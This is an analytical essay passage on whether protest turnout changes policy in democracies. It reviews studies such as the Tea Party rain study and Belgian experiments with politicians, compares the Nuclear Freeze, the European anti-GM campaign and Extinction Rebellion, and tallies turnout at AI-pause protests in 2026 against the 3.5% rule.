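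Shifting a norm may still help a campaign win a change in the law later. According to *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, new laws sometimes set off a change in norms, but those laws themselves result from changing attitudes and growing social pressure. How much that pressure affects the law depends on how officials respond to it, which these experiments did not test because their participants had no officials to persuade.

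## What research finds about protest size and policy in democracies

AI campaigns mostly want elected governments to pass laws. Legislators in a democracy rarely have to fear that the police will change sides, but they can lose the next election, so a large protest may influence them if it changes how people vote or if they believe it will.

As with revolutions, the discontent that brings people out to protest may also change policy without any protest. To separate the effect of protest from that of discontent, Butcher and Pinckney used Friday prayers, which change turnout for reasons unrelated to politics. Researchers who study American protests often use the weather for the same purpose.

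### Rain on Tax Day

The Tea Party was a conservative movement that opposed taxes and government spending under President Obama. On 15 April 2009, the federal tax filing deadline, its supporters rallied in 542 counties. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part, or 0.1% to 0.3% of the population. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain on that day to estimate the rallies' effects.

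The method has three steps:

1. Compare counties with a similar usual chance of rain in April. Wet and dry parts of the country may vote differently, but among counties with the same usual weather, it is largely luck which of them get rain on a particular day.
2. Measure how much the rain reduced turnout. On average 0.16% of a county's population attended a rally, and rain lowered this by 0.08 percentage points, or about half.
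3. Compare what happened later in the rainy and dry counties. Dividing the difference in the outcome by the difference in turnout gives an effect per protester.

Rainy and dry counties had voted much alike in 2008, as we would expect if the rain fell by chance, but their voting diverged after the rallies.

| Outcome | Dry areas compared with rainy ones | Overall average |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance at Tea Party rallies in April 2010 | 0.065 points higher | 0.07% of the population |
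| Strong support for the Tea Party, October 2010 | 5.7 points higher | 12% |
| Republican share of the vote for the House of Representatives, 2010 | 1.6 points higher | 52% |
| Representatives' conservative voting score in 2010, from 0 to 100 | 3.2 to 4.3 points higher | About 40 |
| Democratic representatives who retired before the 2010 election | 9.4 points higher | 4.7% |

Republican votes as a share of the whole population were 1.04 points higher in dry counties. Dividing that by the 0.08-point difference in rally turnout gives about 13 extra Republican votes for each extra protester, so most of the extra votes must have come from people who weren't at a rally. There was little sign that Democrats lost votes, which suggests that the rallies mainly led conservatives to vote who otherwise wouldn't have.

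The voting scores come from the American Conservative Union, which rated representatives on 24 votes in 2010. The difference between dry and rainy districts amounts to about one of those votes. That is a real change in behaviour, but it is small compared with the gap of about 85 points between the average Democrat and the average Republican, and many of the bills would have passed or failed anyway. The result for retirements is less certain because only about a dozen Democrats in the analysis retired.

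### How the rallies may have worked

Representatives may treat a crowd as information about what voters want, but Madestam and colleagues conclude that the rallies also changed people's views and built an organisation. If the rallies had only provided information, representatives should have allowed for the weather, or learned from other sources over the following months what voters in rainy districts wanted. The gap between dry and rainy districts should then have shrunk, but it was at least as large in 2010 as in 2009. Local groups often began when strangers met at a rally, and after April 2009 organisers put much of their effort into fundraising and local chapters.

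This may be why extra protesters helped the Tea Party, while extra turnout on Fridays did not help the movements Butcher and Pinckney studied. A government can discount a crowd that gathered for an unrelated reason, but people who meet in that crowd by chance can still form a group.

The size of these effects is much less certain than their direction. The margin of error for votes per protester runs from about 4 to 21. Neighbouring counties also tend to get the same weather, so 2,758 counties provide far fewer than 2,758 independent comparisons. To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis with rain from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, when no rally was held. On about 9% of those days, rain appeared to affect the Republican vote at least as much as rain on the day of the rally, in either direction. When they combined all their outcomes, the share was only 3%.

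The researchers also estimate that the rallies added 3.2 to 5.8 million Republican votes nationwide. That is about seven votes per protester, well below the 13 in their main analysis, which is another reason to treat these numbers as rough.

Rain can also do more than reduce turnout. Protesters who get wet may go home less inspired, and newspapers may not send a reporter. In the week of the rallies, papers in rainy areas published about a fifth to a quarter fewer articles on the Tea Party. If rain worked partly in these ways, the method overstates the effect of turnout alone.

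### Fourteen waves of protest

The Tea Party may have been unusually successful. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, avoided picking a famous case by using a database of nearly all American protests from 2017 to 2022. They identified 14 waves of protest, on subjects including the environment, gender equality, racial issues, gun control and immigration. For each wave, they tracked online interest, opinions, voting intentions, election results and what politicians did. They compared the whole country before and after the wave began, and checked whether places with more protest changed more than places with less.

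The protests prompted a lot of online activity but had minimal effects on almost everything else. The exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, which increased support for the Democratic Party and legislative activity on racial issues. Gethin and Pons think this wave did more because it was "transgressive", meaning protesters went beyond the accepted forms of demonstration. They also found that protests generally caused no political backlash unless they became violent.

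Between 15 and 26 million people may have joined the 2020 protests at some point. The protests also followed a killing that millions had watched on video, and took place during a pandemic and a presidential campaign. With only one exceptional wave to study, nobody can tell which of these differences, including the protests' size, mattered.

These results partly conflict with the Tea Party study. One movement can achieve a lot even if a typical wave of protests achieves little. The Tea Party rallies also came at the start of a movement that organised for an election 18 months later, while many marches have no such follow-up. The rainfall-based estimates could also be too high. They are imprecise, and imprecise estimates that are large enough to attract attention tend to exaggerate the effect. Journals are also less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

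### What reviews of the evidence conclude

*Do Protests Work?* (Dickens, 2025) reviews five studies that used the weather in this way, and excludes laboratory experiments and simple correlations. Dickens concludes with 90% confidence that protests work in certain contexts. Dickens discloses having donated to PauseAI US, which organises protests, and says it would be welcome news if protests worked, but is nevertheless quite critical of the individual studies.

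In the study of Black Lives Matter, the researchers checked their method on nine periods that should have shown no effect. They found an effect in six, including a two-week period in the spring that began a month before the protests, so Dickens excluded the study. In the study of the 2017 Women's March, rain did not predict turnout, so the researchers used a statistical procedure to select a combination of weather measures instead. They found that the march increased female candidates' share of the vote in 2018.

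The results of a study of the first Earth Day, in 1970, held up under the study's checks. Where it rained that day, people were less supportive of environmental spending in surveys years later, and birth defects were more common in the 1980s. The second finding is surprising because pollution depends heavily on national laws, which apply regardless of the weather at a local event. Only one of the five pollutants the researchers examined showed a clear effect.

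Dickens could combine only the Tea Party and Women's March studies into an estimate of the effect on votes. They suggest that when an extra 1% of the population protests, the candidates they favour gain about 12 percentage points, with a standard error of 4. When Dickens assumed that two equally precise studies had found no effect and gone unpublished, the estimate fell to about 6 points and was no longer statistically significant. This test is deliberately harsh, but it shows how much the estimate depends on two studies.

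In 2022, Social Change Lab, a protest research group, published a broader review that drew on published studies, opinion polls, interviews with experts and policymakers, and a cost-effectiveness analysis. Dickens reports that the group has strong confidence that protest movements can achieve their intended outcomes in North America and Western Europe. It has medium confidence that they can shift votes by 2% to 5% and public opinion by up to 10%. It has only low confidence that they can influence policymakers' beliefs or policy itself, the most important outcome for a campaign for a new law, because it found little or mixed evidence.

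Dickens agrees with the strong and medium ratings but did not assess the low ones. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Protest movements how effective are they* objects to how the group rated the evidence. The commenter argues that if researchers ran 1,000 studies of something with no effect, about 50 would find a significant effect by chance, and the group's standards would count those 50 as strong evidence. The commenter also doubts the group's surveys before and after major protests, because people who have just heard about a protest may give the answer they think the interviewer wants.

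Other recent evidence also points to small changes in opinion. According to the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026*, Brehm and Gruhl found that Germans were 1.2% more likely to say they were concerned about the climate in the two weeks after a climate protest. The fund reports this modest effect even though it supports climate activism and so has an interest in showing that protest works.

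### What politicians respond to

Experiments can measure how politicians react to protests without relying on the weather to vary turnout. Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, tested the four signals that Charles Tilly thought made a protest persuasive: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. In 2015, they showed 269 Belgian members of parliament, ministers and party leaders television reports of an invented demonstration for a clearer and more humane asylum procedure.

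Each politician watched two versions of the report. In some versions about 500 people marched, and in others more than 5,000. The marchers either all had the same demand or also called for peace in Syria. They behaved calmly or broke shop windows, and had another protest planned or did not. After each report, the politicians rated on scales from 0 to 10 how much the protest interested them, how far they agreed with it and whether they would act on it.

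The larger crowd raised all three ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and unity had about the same effect. Calm behaviour increased agreement by 0.4 points but had no clear effect on interest or willingness to act. Plans for another protest made little difference. A protest with all four strengths scored 6.4 for agreement, compared with 5.3 for one with none.

Politicians' existing views mattered far more than crowd size. The model predicts an agreement score of 8.6 for the most sympathetic kind of politician and 2.4 for the least sympathetic. A campaign might therefore gain more by replacing one opponent in parliament than by making its march ten times larger, although it can't always choose between the two. The researchers found no sign that a politician's prior views changed the effect of crowd size, so a large protest may nudge opponents as well as allies.

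The voiceover in the reports described the crowd of 500 as much smaller than expected and the crowd of 5,000 as much larger than expected, so the politicians may have been responding to the surprise rather than the size. If so, a campaign that announces a target of 100,000 and gets 60,000 could make a worse impression than one that expects 20,000 and gets 40,000.

A later Belgian experiment found that size mattered less. Leuschner (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests*, described housing protests to 1,003 local politicians and asked how they would respond. Peaceful protests made them more willing to listen to the demands, meet the protesters and raise the issue in their party. Large protests made them more likely to talk to party colleagues, but also to use the police to manage the event. The politicians did not expect a large crowd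 to include a larger share of their own voters. Making the demand more specific had no effect.

The two experiments differ in the issue, the level of government and the responses available, so they don't directly contradict each other. A national politician sees a large march on the news, but a local one may also have to close roads for it. A large protest may help get an issue discussed but make it harder for protesters to meet the people they want to persuade.

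Researchers also disagree about the effects of disruption. In Leuschner's experiment, left-wing politicians were as willing to listen to protesters who had occupied an abandoned house as to peaceful ones. Druckman, Manekin and colleagues (2025), in *Race, Violence, and the Effectiveness of Protest*, found that violent protests met with disapproval but still led to a policy response. Among nonviolent protests, only those by Black protesters led to a policy response, even though they received less approval than those by white protesters. However, Dickens cites research by Wasow on the 1960s, which used rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protests and found that they reduced white voters' support for the protesters' cause. Approval and policy can evidently move in opposite directions, so a poll about a protest is a poor measure of whether it worked.

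### Public support and how much voters care

Protest is only one way legislators learn what people want. A campaign backed by a large majority would have little need to march if public support were enough by itself.

Burstein's *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* examines how strongly public opinion affects what Congress does. Most of the studies in Burstein's earlier review of published research find that opinion substantially influences policy, even after accounting for the activities of political organisations and elites. The influence is stronger on salient issues, meaning those that matter a lot to voters. Wouters and Walgrave, summarising this work, write that politicians have more freedom to serve special interests on the many issues the public isn't watching.

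In a hypothetical district, 70% of voters support a new safety law and 30% oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, backing the law would gain the representative 0.7% of voters and lose 3%, so voting against the majority would be safer. Opinion polls on AI usually measure how many people support a policy, but not how many would change their vote over it.

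The published studies may also make governments look more responsive than they are. Pollsters mostly ask about prominent issues, on which politicians have the most reason to follow the public. Suppose a legislature considers 100 issues and pollsters ask about 20 of them. If policy follows the majority on 15 of those 20 but on only half of the other 80, a researcher who studies only the polled issues will find that the public gets its way 75% of the time, although the figure for all 100 issues is 55%.

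*Democracy's Denominator* describes an attempt to avoid this problem by starting from hundreds of issues on the American policy agenda between 1947 and 2000. Across these issues, public opinion had little or no relationship with policy. This is compatible with the finding that opinion matters on prominent issues, but it means that majority support for an obscure proposal may have very little effect on policy.

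Protest could help by making an issue more prominent. The larger crowd in Wouters and Walgrave's experiment increased politicians' interest, and most of the protests that Gethin and Pons studied increased online activity. But in their data that activity seldom led to changes in votes or laws, and people who search and post about an issue for a week may no longer be angry about it by the next election.

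### Gradual effects and sudden results

None of these studies found a threshold, but none could have detected one. Detecting a threshold requires data on protests of many sizes, with enough cases just below and just above the suspected point. Wouters and Walgrave compared only two sizes. Leuschner likewise compared larger protests with smaller ones and didn't trace what happens as a crowd grows. Gethin and Pons studied 14 protest waves, only one of which had marked effects.

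The Tea Party study covers many rallies, but the rain method reduces them to one average effect per protester. If rallies drew 1,000 people in dry counties and 500 in rainy ones, and every protester brought in 12 votes, the dry counties would gain 6,000 more votes than the rainy ones. The difference would be the same if a rally of fewer than 800 people achieved nothing and a larger one always brought in 6,000 votes. The researchers' calculation would give 12 votes per protester in both cases.

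A dose-response relation is still the more natural reading. A rally that helps people meet, persuade their neighbours and start local groups should do more of this as more people come, and there is no obvious size at which the effect would suddenly begin. But the effect must weaken at some point. At 12.6 votes per protester, the unrounded estimate, a turnout of 3.5% would produce extra Republican votes equal to about 44% of the population, when only about 28% voted for either party in 2010. So a campaign can't predict the effect of a huge rally by scaling up the effect of a small one.

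The Tea Party rallies are the clearest evidence against a 3.5% minimum, because they had measurable effects with an average turnout less than a twentieth of that. In Belgium, 5,000 people are about 0.04% of the population.

Democracies have thresholds in their voting rules. If all 435 members of the House of Representatives vote, a bill passes with 218 votes and fails with 217. In congressional districts, dry weather on Tax Day raised the Republican share of the vote by 1.9 points. In a two-candidate race, that is enough for a Republican who would otherwise have won 49% to win the seat, but one who would have won 40% still loses. A gradual effect on voters can therefore produce a sudden change in who governs. The number of protesters needed depends on how close the race or the vote is, which varies by place and year, so no fixed share of the national population can predict it.

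### Small protests

There is very little good evidence about protests of dozens or hundreds of people, which is the size most new campaigns can gather. Dickens points out that all the weather studies cover large, nationwide American protests, whose demands probably weren't far outside what people already considered acceptable. A small protest for a more radical demand might have less effect or might backfire.

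Individual Tea Party rallies were fairly modest in size, with an average attendance of 815 per county and far fewer in many counties. But each was part of a national event held on a single day, with national television coverage and a major party ready to benefit. A protest of 800 people on its own might well achieve less.

The Belgian experiment with television reports also doesn't show whether a march of 500 people does more good than no march, because every politician in it saw a protest. It shows only that 5,000 marchers made a better impression than 500.

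News coverage is one area where a minimum size is plausible, because an editor either runs a story or doesn't. An unreported protest can reach only the people who pass it. The minimum would depend on the town, the competing news and how unusual the protest is. For example, television may cover twelve people who chain themselves to a gate but not 300 with placards.

Small protests can also reach a politician directly. Leuschner found that peacefulness did more than size to make local politicians willing to meet protesters and hear their demands. A few dozen constituents outside a representative's office could plausibly get a meeting, and a campaign can easily test this by comparing how often its meeting requests succeed with and without a protest beforehand.

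## What earlier campaigns against technologies and emissions achieved

Statistical studies of protest average over many events, few of which aimed to stop a technology, so AI campaigners often argue from particular cases. In *Freeze AI!*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) presents the American nuclear freeze campaign as the example to follow, and organisers modelled their "Freeze AI" actions that autumn on it. Others look to the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops, which won a great deal with small crowds. A third case is Extinction Rebellion (XR), a climate movement that built its strategy around the 3.5% threshold several years before Stop AI did.

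### The Nuclear Freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, published a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Both sides would stop together, so opponents could not easily call it a surrender. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, campaigners planned to win over peace groups, then major interest groups, then the wider public, and only then bring the issue into elections.

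In March 1982, 159 of 180 town meetings in Vermont voted for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Ten states held referendums on a freeze that autumn, and it won in nine. Together with votes in Washington, D.C., and 37 cities and counties, these covered about a third of the American electorate. In five polls taken in 1983, an average of 72% of people supported a freeze and 20% opposed it.

The march in New York on 12 June 1982 was the largest political rally in US history up to then. Most accounts put attendance at about a million, although a photo caption in Cortright (2022), *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, gives 750,000. The US population was about 232 million, so peak participation was between 0.3% and 0.4%, and reaching 3.5% would have taken 8 million people. If 72% of the whole population backed the freeze, at most one supporter in 170 was at the march, compared with the roughly one in eighteen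 that Stop AI's plan needs.

The nuclear freeze campaign did not get a freeze. Members of Congress introduced resolutions earlier than the organisers had wanted, then muddled the wording with amendments. The House of Representatives approved a non-binding version in May 1983, which according to Cortright had no substantive impact on the nuclear build-up. The Senate rejected a similar one. In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform and lost 49 of the 50 states to President Reagan, who never negotiated a freeze. News coverage had already declined, and the movement shrank.

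### Who deserves credit for the arms treaties

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, and in 1991 they agreed to cut their long-range weapons. By the end of 1992 neither Washington nor Moscow was testing nuclear weapons. Wittner gives the antinuclear movement much of the credit for this, and an article from the University of Notre Dame (2025) likewise says that the campaigns of the 1980s helped to end the arms race.

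There is good evidence that the campaign worried the White House. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, chaired a group of officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies who were to speak against the freeze around the country. He later told Wittner that they had feared losing congressional support for new weapons, and perhaps the 1984 election. Declassified internal memos record similar concerns. In April 1982 Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

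But that was two months before the New York march. Reagan had also proposed the "zero option" in November 1981, offering to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. According to History News Network, State Department official Richard Burt told a peace activist that the administration got the idea from protesters' banners. It adopted the idea partly to weaken those protesters. So protest, much of it European, probably affected the American position, but the largest crowd came too late to explain either change.

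The treaties came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. Wittner argues that the movement also helped here, because Gorbachev met its leaders and said that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. The failing Soviet economy also gave Gorbachev a strong reason to spend less on weapons, whatever Western campaigners thought. ZNetwork quotes George Bush taking the opposite view to Wittner, that the Russians couldn't keep up with Reagan's build-up and that listening to the "nuclear freezers" would have prolonged the Cold War.

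Neither side can show what would have happened without the movement. When Wittner presented his case at the Wilson Center, a retired arms negotiator and a former editor of the State Department's historical records broadly agreed with it but disputed important points. Reagan's change of position may even have kept the campaign from winning its original demand, the freeze. According to an argument published by the Foreign Policy Association, his embrace of disarmament weakened the movement, and people lost sight of the freeze itself.

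The movement's influence is easier to trace in Congress. A parallel campaign lobbied for five years against the MX, a new long-range missile, and helped cut the planned number from 200 to 50. From 1985, freeze groups also pressed Congress to stop paying for nuclear tests, and both houses eventually voted to do so. Cortright, who recounts these successes, isn't a neutral judge, since he led the disarmament group SANE in the 1980s. Still, a vote on a budget is firmer evidence than a change in a president's tone. These votes followed years of lobbying by people who kept going after the big march.

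### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The campaign against GM crops got closer to its goals with far fewer people. Activists dressed as superheroes to occupy Monsanto's offices, stripped at the World Food Summit and destroyed trial crops, but none of their protests in the late 1990s seems to have drawn tens of thousands of people. Even 20,000 people would have been only 0.03% of Britain's population.

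So few people sufficed partly because they could pressure supermarkets. In March 1998 Iceland Foods, a British chain, announced that it would stop using GM ingredients in its own-brand goods. Mohorčich (2018), in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us...*, describes how other companies followed with similar announcements, until virtually every major supermarket chain and food manufacturer in Europe had made one.

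A hypothetical example shows how few customers this can take. Suppose a chain sells £1 billion of food a year and keeps 25p of every pound after paying its suppliers. Replacing GM ingredients would cost it £1 million a year. If 0.4% of its customers would otherwise shop elsewhere, it would lose £4 million in sales and £1 million in earnings, which is as much as replacing the ingredients would cost. Hardly any customers would leave over the change, because the GM ingredients didn't make the food noticeably better or cheaper.

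Once one chain has switched, unhappy customers have somewhere to go, so the other chains risk losing more of them. Manufacturers then have to follow, because supermarkets won't stock their products otherwise. This is a real tipping process, but it takes place among companies. What matters is the share of a chain's customers who might leave, and how large that share must be depends on the chain's costs and profit margins.

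Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, argues that the campaign succeeded in large part because of the industry's structure. Protest could also change decisions inside companies. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German pharmaceutical firms, found that the movement weakened the managers who championed biotechnology and made investing in it seem more uncertain. Some of the firms moved investment away from biotechnology projects in Germany.

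The European Union's approval procedure gave campaigners a second opportunity. Ministers from the 15 member states voted on new GM crops, and larger countries had more votes. Approval took 62 of the 87 votes, so 26 were enough to block it. ASIL's *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* names the five countries that opposed new approvals in June 1999: Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg. Together they had 30 votes. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could have approved crops itself when the ministers were deadlocked, but it did not.

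The United States challenged this at the World Trade Organization. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the panel found that a general de facto moratorium had applied from June 1999 to August 2003. InforMEA explains that the moratorium was de facto because nobody had formally adopted it.

Campaigners therefore needed only a few governments on their side. By 1999 a majority of people in all five blocking countries opposed GM food, from 51% in Italy to 81% in Greece, and the environment ministers of France and Italy belonged to Green parties. Majority opposition wasn't enough by itself. In Britain opposition had risen from 33% in 1996 to just over half, but the government did not join the five.

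The activists weren't responsible for all of that opposition. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. The disease was unrelated to genetic modification, but the admission gave people a reason to distrust official assurances about food. Press coverage of GM food was also growing. Mohorčich cites research by Gaskell, who found that opposition grew more where coverage had grown more, and that the amount of coverage seemed to matter more than its tone.

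Schurman and Munro (2009), in *Targeting capital*, compare the British movement against GM food, which effectively closed the country's market for it, with its American counterpart, which had a negligible impact. They attribute much of the difference to how the food industry worked in each country. Public opinion probably also contributed, since as many as 73% of Americans supported GM technology in 1995. American activists did better where they could pressure a few large buyers. For example, restaurant chains worried about campaigns over GM french fries, and farmers stopped growing GM potatoes.

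The campaign kept GM crops out of most European fields even after the EU lifted the moratorium in 2004. When Mohorčich was writing, EU farmers could legally grow only one, an insect-resistant maize planted mainly in Spain. The campaign did not stop GM crops from spreading elsewhere. The area planted with them worldwide grew from 40 million hectares in 1999 to 185 million in 2016.

### How Extinction Rebellion came to rely on 3.5%

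Extinction Rebellion (XR) began in Britain in late 2018. According to Sierra Club's *Climate Activists Are Rebelling. Are Politicians Finally Listening?*, it demanded that the government declare a climate emergency, cut greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by 2025 and create a citizens' assembly to advise on how to do it.

In *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, Matthews (2020) traces how the 3.5% rule spread through the movement. Matthews belongs to XR in New Zealand and writes as a sympathetic critic. Chenoweth's talk made the rule easy to pass on because viewers could learn the number without learning which campaigns it came from. By 2019 XR claimed on its American website that governments facing sustained resistance from 3.5% of the population "inevitably concede or collapse". Its New York group promised in a video that "3.5% Participation = Always Successful".

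The number also changed as people repeated it. Speaker notes for XR's public talk said that 1% to 3% was enough, and Gail Bradbrook, one of XR's founders, told an interviewer that it took between 1% and 3.4%. Chenoweth's rule does not predict whether movements that small will succeed.

Matthews mainly objects that the NAVCO data do not cover what XR was trying to do. They contain no campaign for an environmental law, and no nonviolent campaign from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Australia or New Zealand, all countries where XR was active. The missing countries matter because elected governments have more ways to respond to protest. An autocrat may have little choice but to use force, which can turn more people against the regime. A democratic government can grant part of a demand, give the movement's leaders a role, or draw them into a long official process. Chenoweth's own warning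 about reform movements dates back at least to a 2016 radio interview, two years before XR began.

Rupert Read, an XR spokesperson, told members in 2019 to treat 3.5% as a side-effect of appealing to a broad public rather than as the goal.

Matthews argues that the rule drew XR towards mass disruption in capital cities and away from lobbying, school strikes and direct action against fossil-fuel producers. Matthews doesn't claim to have shown that those alternatives would have worked better, but movements sometimes adopt tactics for poor reasons. In the 1980s, American students built replicas of South African shantytowns to press their colleges to sell investments linked to apartheid. The tactic spread quickly because it attracted attention, but Matthews cites research by Soule showing that colleges with shantytowns sold their investments more slowly than colleges without them.

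Campaigners in one democracy, New Zealand, reached the threshold of 3.5% of the population on 27 September 2019, when about 170,000 people joined a climate strike. Greenpeace's branch there declared that this was "enough to change our world". Six weeks later parliament passed a law with a net-zero target for 2050 and a separate target for methane. The government had introduced the bill in May, so the strike may have helped it through parliament but can't have been why it was introduced.

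### What Extinction Rebellion achieved in Britain

In Britain, 3.5% of the population is about 2.4 million people, and Extinction Rebellion never came close to mobilising that many. In its most influential protest, in April 2019, thousands of activists blocked roads and bridges in central London for ten days, and police arrested more than 1,100 people. The House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 1 May.

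Declaring a climate emergency was XR's first demand, but Parliament's declaration changed little. DW's *British Parliament declares 'climate emergency'* (2019) describes it as a non-binding opposition motion with no direct consequences for policy. MPs approved it without a vote, and RNZ reports that the environment secretary, Michael Gove, acknowledged an emergency but didn't back Labour's demand to declare one.

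XR was also not alone in pushing for it. British newspapers mentioned climate change more often that April than in any previous month, but Quartz's *Extinction Rebellion succeeded where most climate protests fail* points out that the BBC had just shown a David Attenborough documentary on it and that Greta Thunberg had visited British politicians. The trade publication edie also lists a report from the government's climate advisers among the pressures. In a government survey that March, about four in five people already said they were concerned about climate change.

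In June 2019, two months after XR's blockades, Parliament changed the legal target for 2050 from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero. The process behind this change had begun before XR held a mass protest. The energy secretary, Greg Clark, told MPs in the House of Commons' *Net Zero Emissions Target* (2019) debate that the government had asked its advisers in October 2018 to review the target, after a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming. The advisers recommended net zero by 2050, 25 years later than XR wanted.

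The protests may have made the government quicker to accept that advice. When the minister Chris Skidmore asked MPs to approve the new target, he mentioned calls for action "from Greta Thunberg to David Attenborough, from schoolchildren to women's institutes" (Hansard, 2019). He did not mention XR, but we can't conclude much from that, because a minister has good reason not to credit protesters who block roads. Six parliamentary committees also convened a citizens' assembly on climate in 2020, though it could only advise.

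XR later tried to attract more people. Limb (2023) reports in *Over 60,000 people came out for XR's climate protest* that XR gave up roadblocks and joined some 200 other organisations for The Big One, a four-day protest at Westminster in April 2023. The protesters wanted emergency citizens' assemblies and an end to new fossil-fuel projects, and they gave the government a deadline, which it let pass.

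Extinction Rebellion UK's *The Big One's message to the government* puts the turnout at more than 60,000. The University of Exeter's *"Significant work" needed to involve Black and Asian communities in environmental demonstrations* puts it at 50,000, and Waging Nonviolence (2023) puts it at 100,000. These estimates amount to between 0.07% and 0.15% of the population over four days, so peak participation on a single day was probably lower.

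Waging Nonviolence calls the lack of impact of XR's 2023 protest "astonishing" and says the press showed almost no interest. A few days earlier, one Just Stop Oil protester had disrupted the World Snooker Championship and attracted about as much interest on Google. In 2019 XR was new and its protests happened to coincide with a government decision on emissions, but it had neither advantage in 2023. Its experience therefore doesn't show that big crowds are useless, but it does suggest that a campaign can increase its turnout and still get less attention, particularly if it gives up the tactics that made it newsworthy. XR drew a different conclusion, and promised to build "a critical mass of the population" that the government could not ignore.

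### Campaigns missing from the list

Like the NAVCO data, this list probably leaves out many failures, because people remember campaigns that were large, unusual or successful. Suppose 50 campaigns have tried to stop a technology with crowds under 0.5% of the population, and five succeeded. If people remember all five successes but only five failures, they will think half of such campaigns succeed, when the true figure is one in ten.

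The GM campaign shows that a campaign in a democracy can change policy without 3.5% of the population taking part, and the Nuclear Freeze shows that a campaign can have a large majority in the polls and still not get what it asks for. But a few cases can't establish how often a campaign of a given size succeeds. To find that out, researchers would need to list campaigns before knowing how they ended.

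The table includes the American movement against GM crops, which campaigners seldom mention. Turnout is a poor guide to what these four campaigns won, since the campaign with the largest crowd did not get the freeze it marched for and the clearest victory involved no large crowd.

| Campaign | Peak participation | Public support | Main demand | What changed | How soon | Credit due to the campaign |
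|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Freeze, United States | 750,000 to 1 million (0.3% to 0.4%) | 72% for a freeze | A US–Soviet halt to testing, production and deployment | No freeze; later, fewer MX missiles, arms treaties and an end to testing | Treaties 5 and 9 years after the march | Disputed for the treaties, firmer for the votes in Congress |
| GM crops, Europe | Probably under 0.05% of any large country | 51% to 81% opposed GM food in the five blocking countries | Keep GM crops and food out | Retailers dropped GM ingredients; the EU stopped new approvals until 2004 | Within about 3 years of the first imports | Fairly firm for retailers, less so for the moratorium |
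| GM crops, United States | No large protests | Low; up to 73% supported GM technology in 1995 | Keep GM crops and food out | A few crops, such as potatoes, left the market | By the early 2000s | Moderate for those crops; negligible impact overall |
| Extinction Rebellion, Britain | Thousands in 2019; 50,000 to 100,000 over four days in 2023 (0.07% to 0.15%) | About 80% concerned about climate change, which is not the same as backing XR's demands | Emergency declaration, net zero by 2025, citizens' assembly | Symbolic declaration, net zero by 2050, advisory assembly | Declaration and new target within 8 months, assembly in 2020 | Moderate for the declaration, weak for the 2050 target |

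## What AI campaigns have mobilised and achieved so far

AI campaigns look much closer in size to the movement against GM crops than to the Nuclear Freeze. By December 2026, the largest London march had drawn about 1,000 people, while 3.5% of the population would be 2.4 million in the UK and 12 million in the United States. Yet members of Congress have introduced several bills on advanced AI, and Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has delayed training its next model. The dates of these events, and who else was pressing for them, give some idea of how much campaigners contributed.

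### Crowds in the hundreds

On 28 February 2026, protesters marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* puts the crowd at about 300 at its peak, and PauseAI (2026), one of the two main organisers, says more than 300. The other, Pull the Plug, counted 500 over the whole day, including an assembly afterwards. *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026), a column that seems to be about the same march, describes 100 activists at the opening rally. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembers "thousands".

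Most of these numbers are compatible. People join a march late and leave before the speeches, so 100 at the start, 300 at the peak and 500 over the day could all be right. Peak participation, the measure used for the 3.5% figure, would be 300. The claim of "thousands" doesn't match any other count.

PauseAI's British branch marched again on 21 November, from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* that hundreds took part. The Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, in *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, and Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, both put the number at about 1,000. Neither explains who counted the marchers, and both may be repeating the organisers' figure, so 1,000 is best treated as an upper estimate.

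Two weeks later, on 5 December, Pull The Plug and Extinction Rebellion led another march along much the same route. In *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, Royle (2026) reported hundreds of marchers for Socialist Worker, which supported the march and had no reason to understate its size. On the same day, several hundred people joined a PauseAI protest in Stockholm, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026).

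The American walkout of 20 October was much more dispersed. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses, but only about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. A rally in the same city a month earlier was no bigger (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

| Protest | Reported turnout | Share of national population | Growth needed to reach 3.5% |
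|---|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February 2026 | About 300 at peak | 0.0004% | 8,000-fold |
| United States, 20 October 2026 | About two dozen at OpenAI; no reliable national total | Unknown | Unknown |
| London, 21 November 2026 | Hundreds to about 1,000 | At most 0.0014% | At least 2,400-fold |
| London, 5 December 2026 | Hundreds | Below 0.0015% | More than 2,400-fold |
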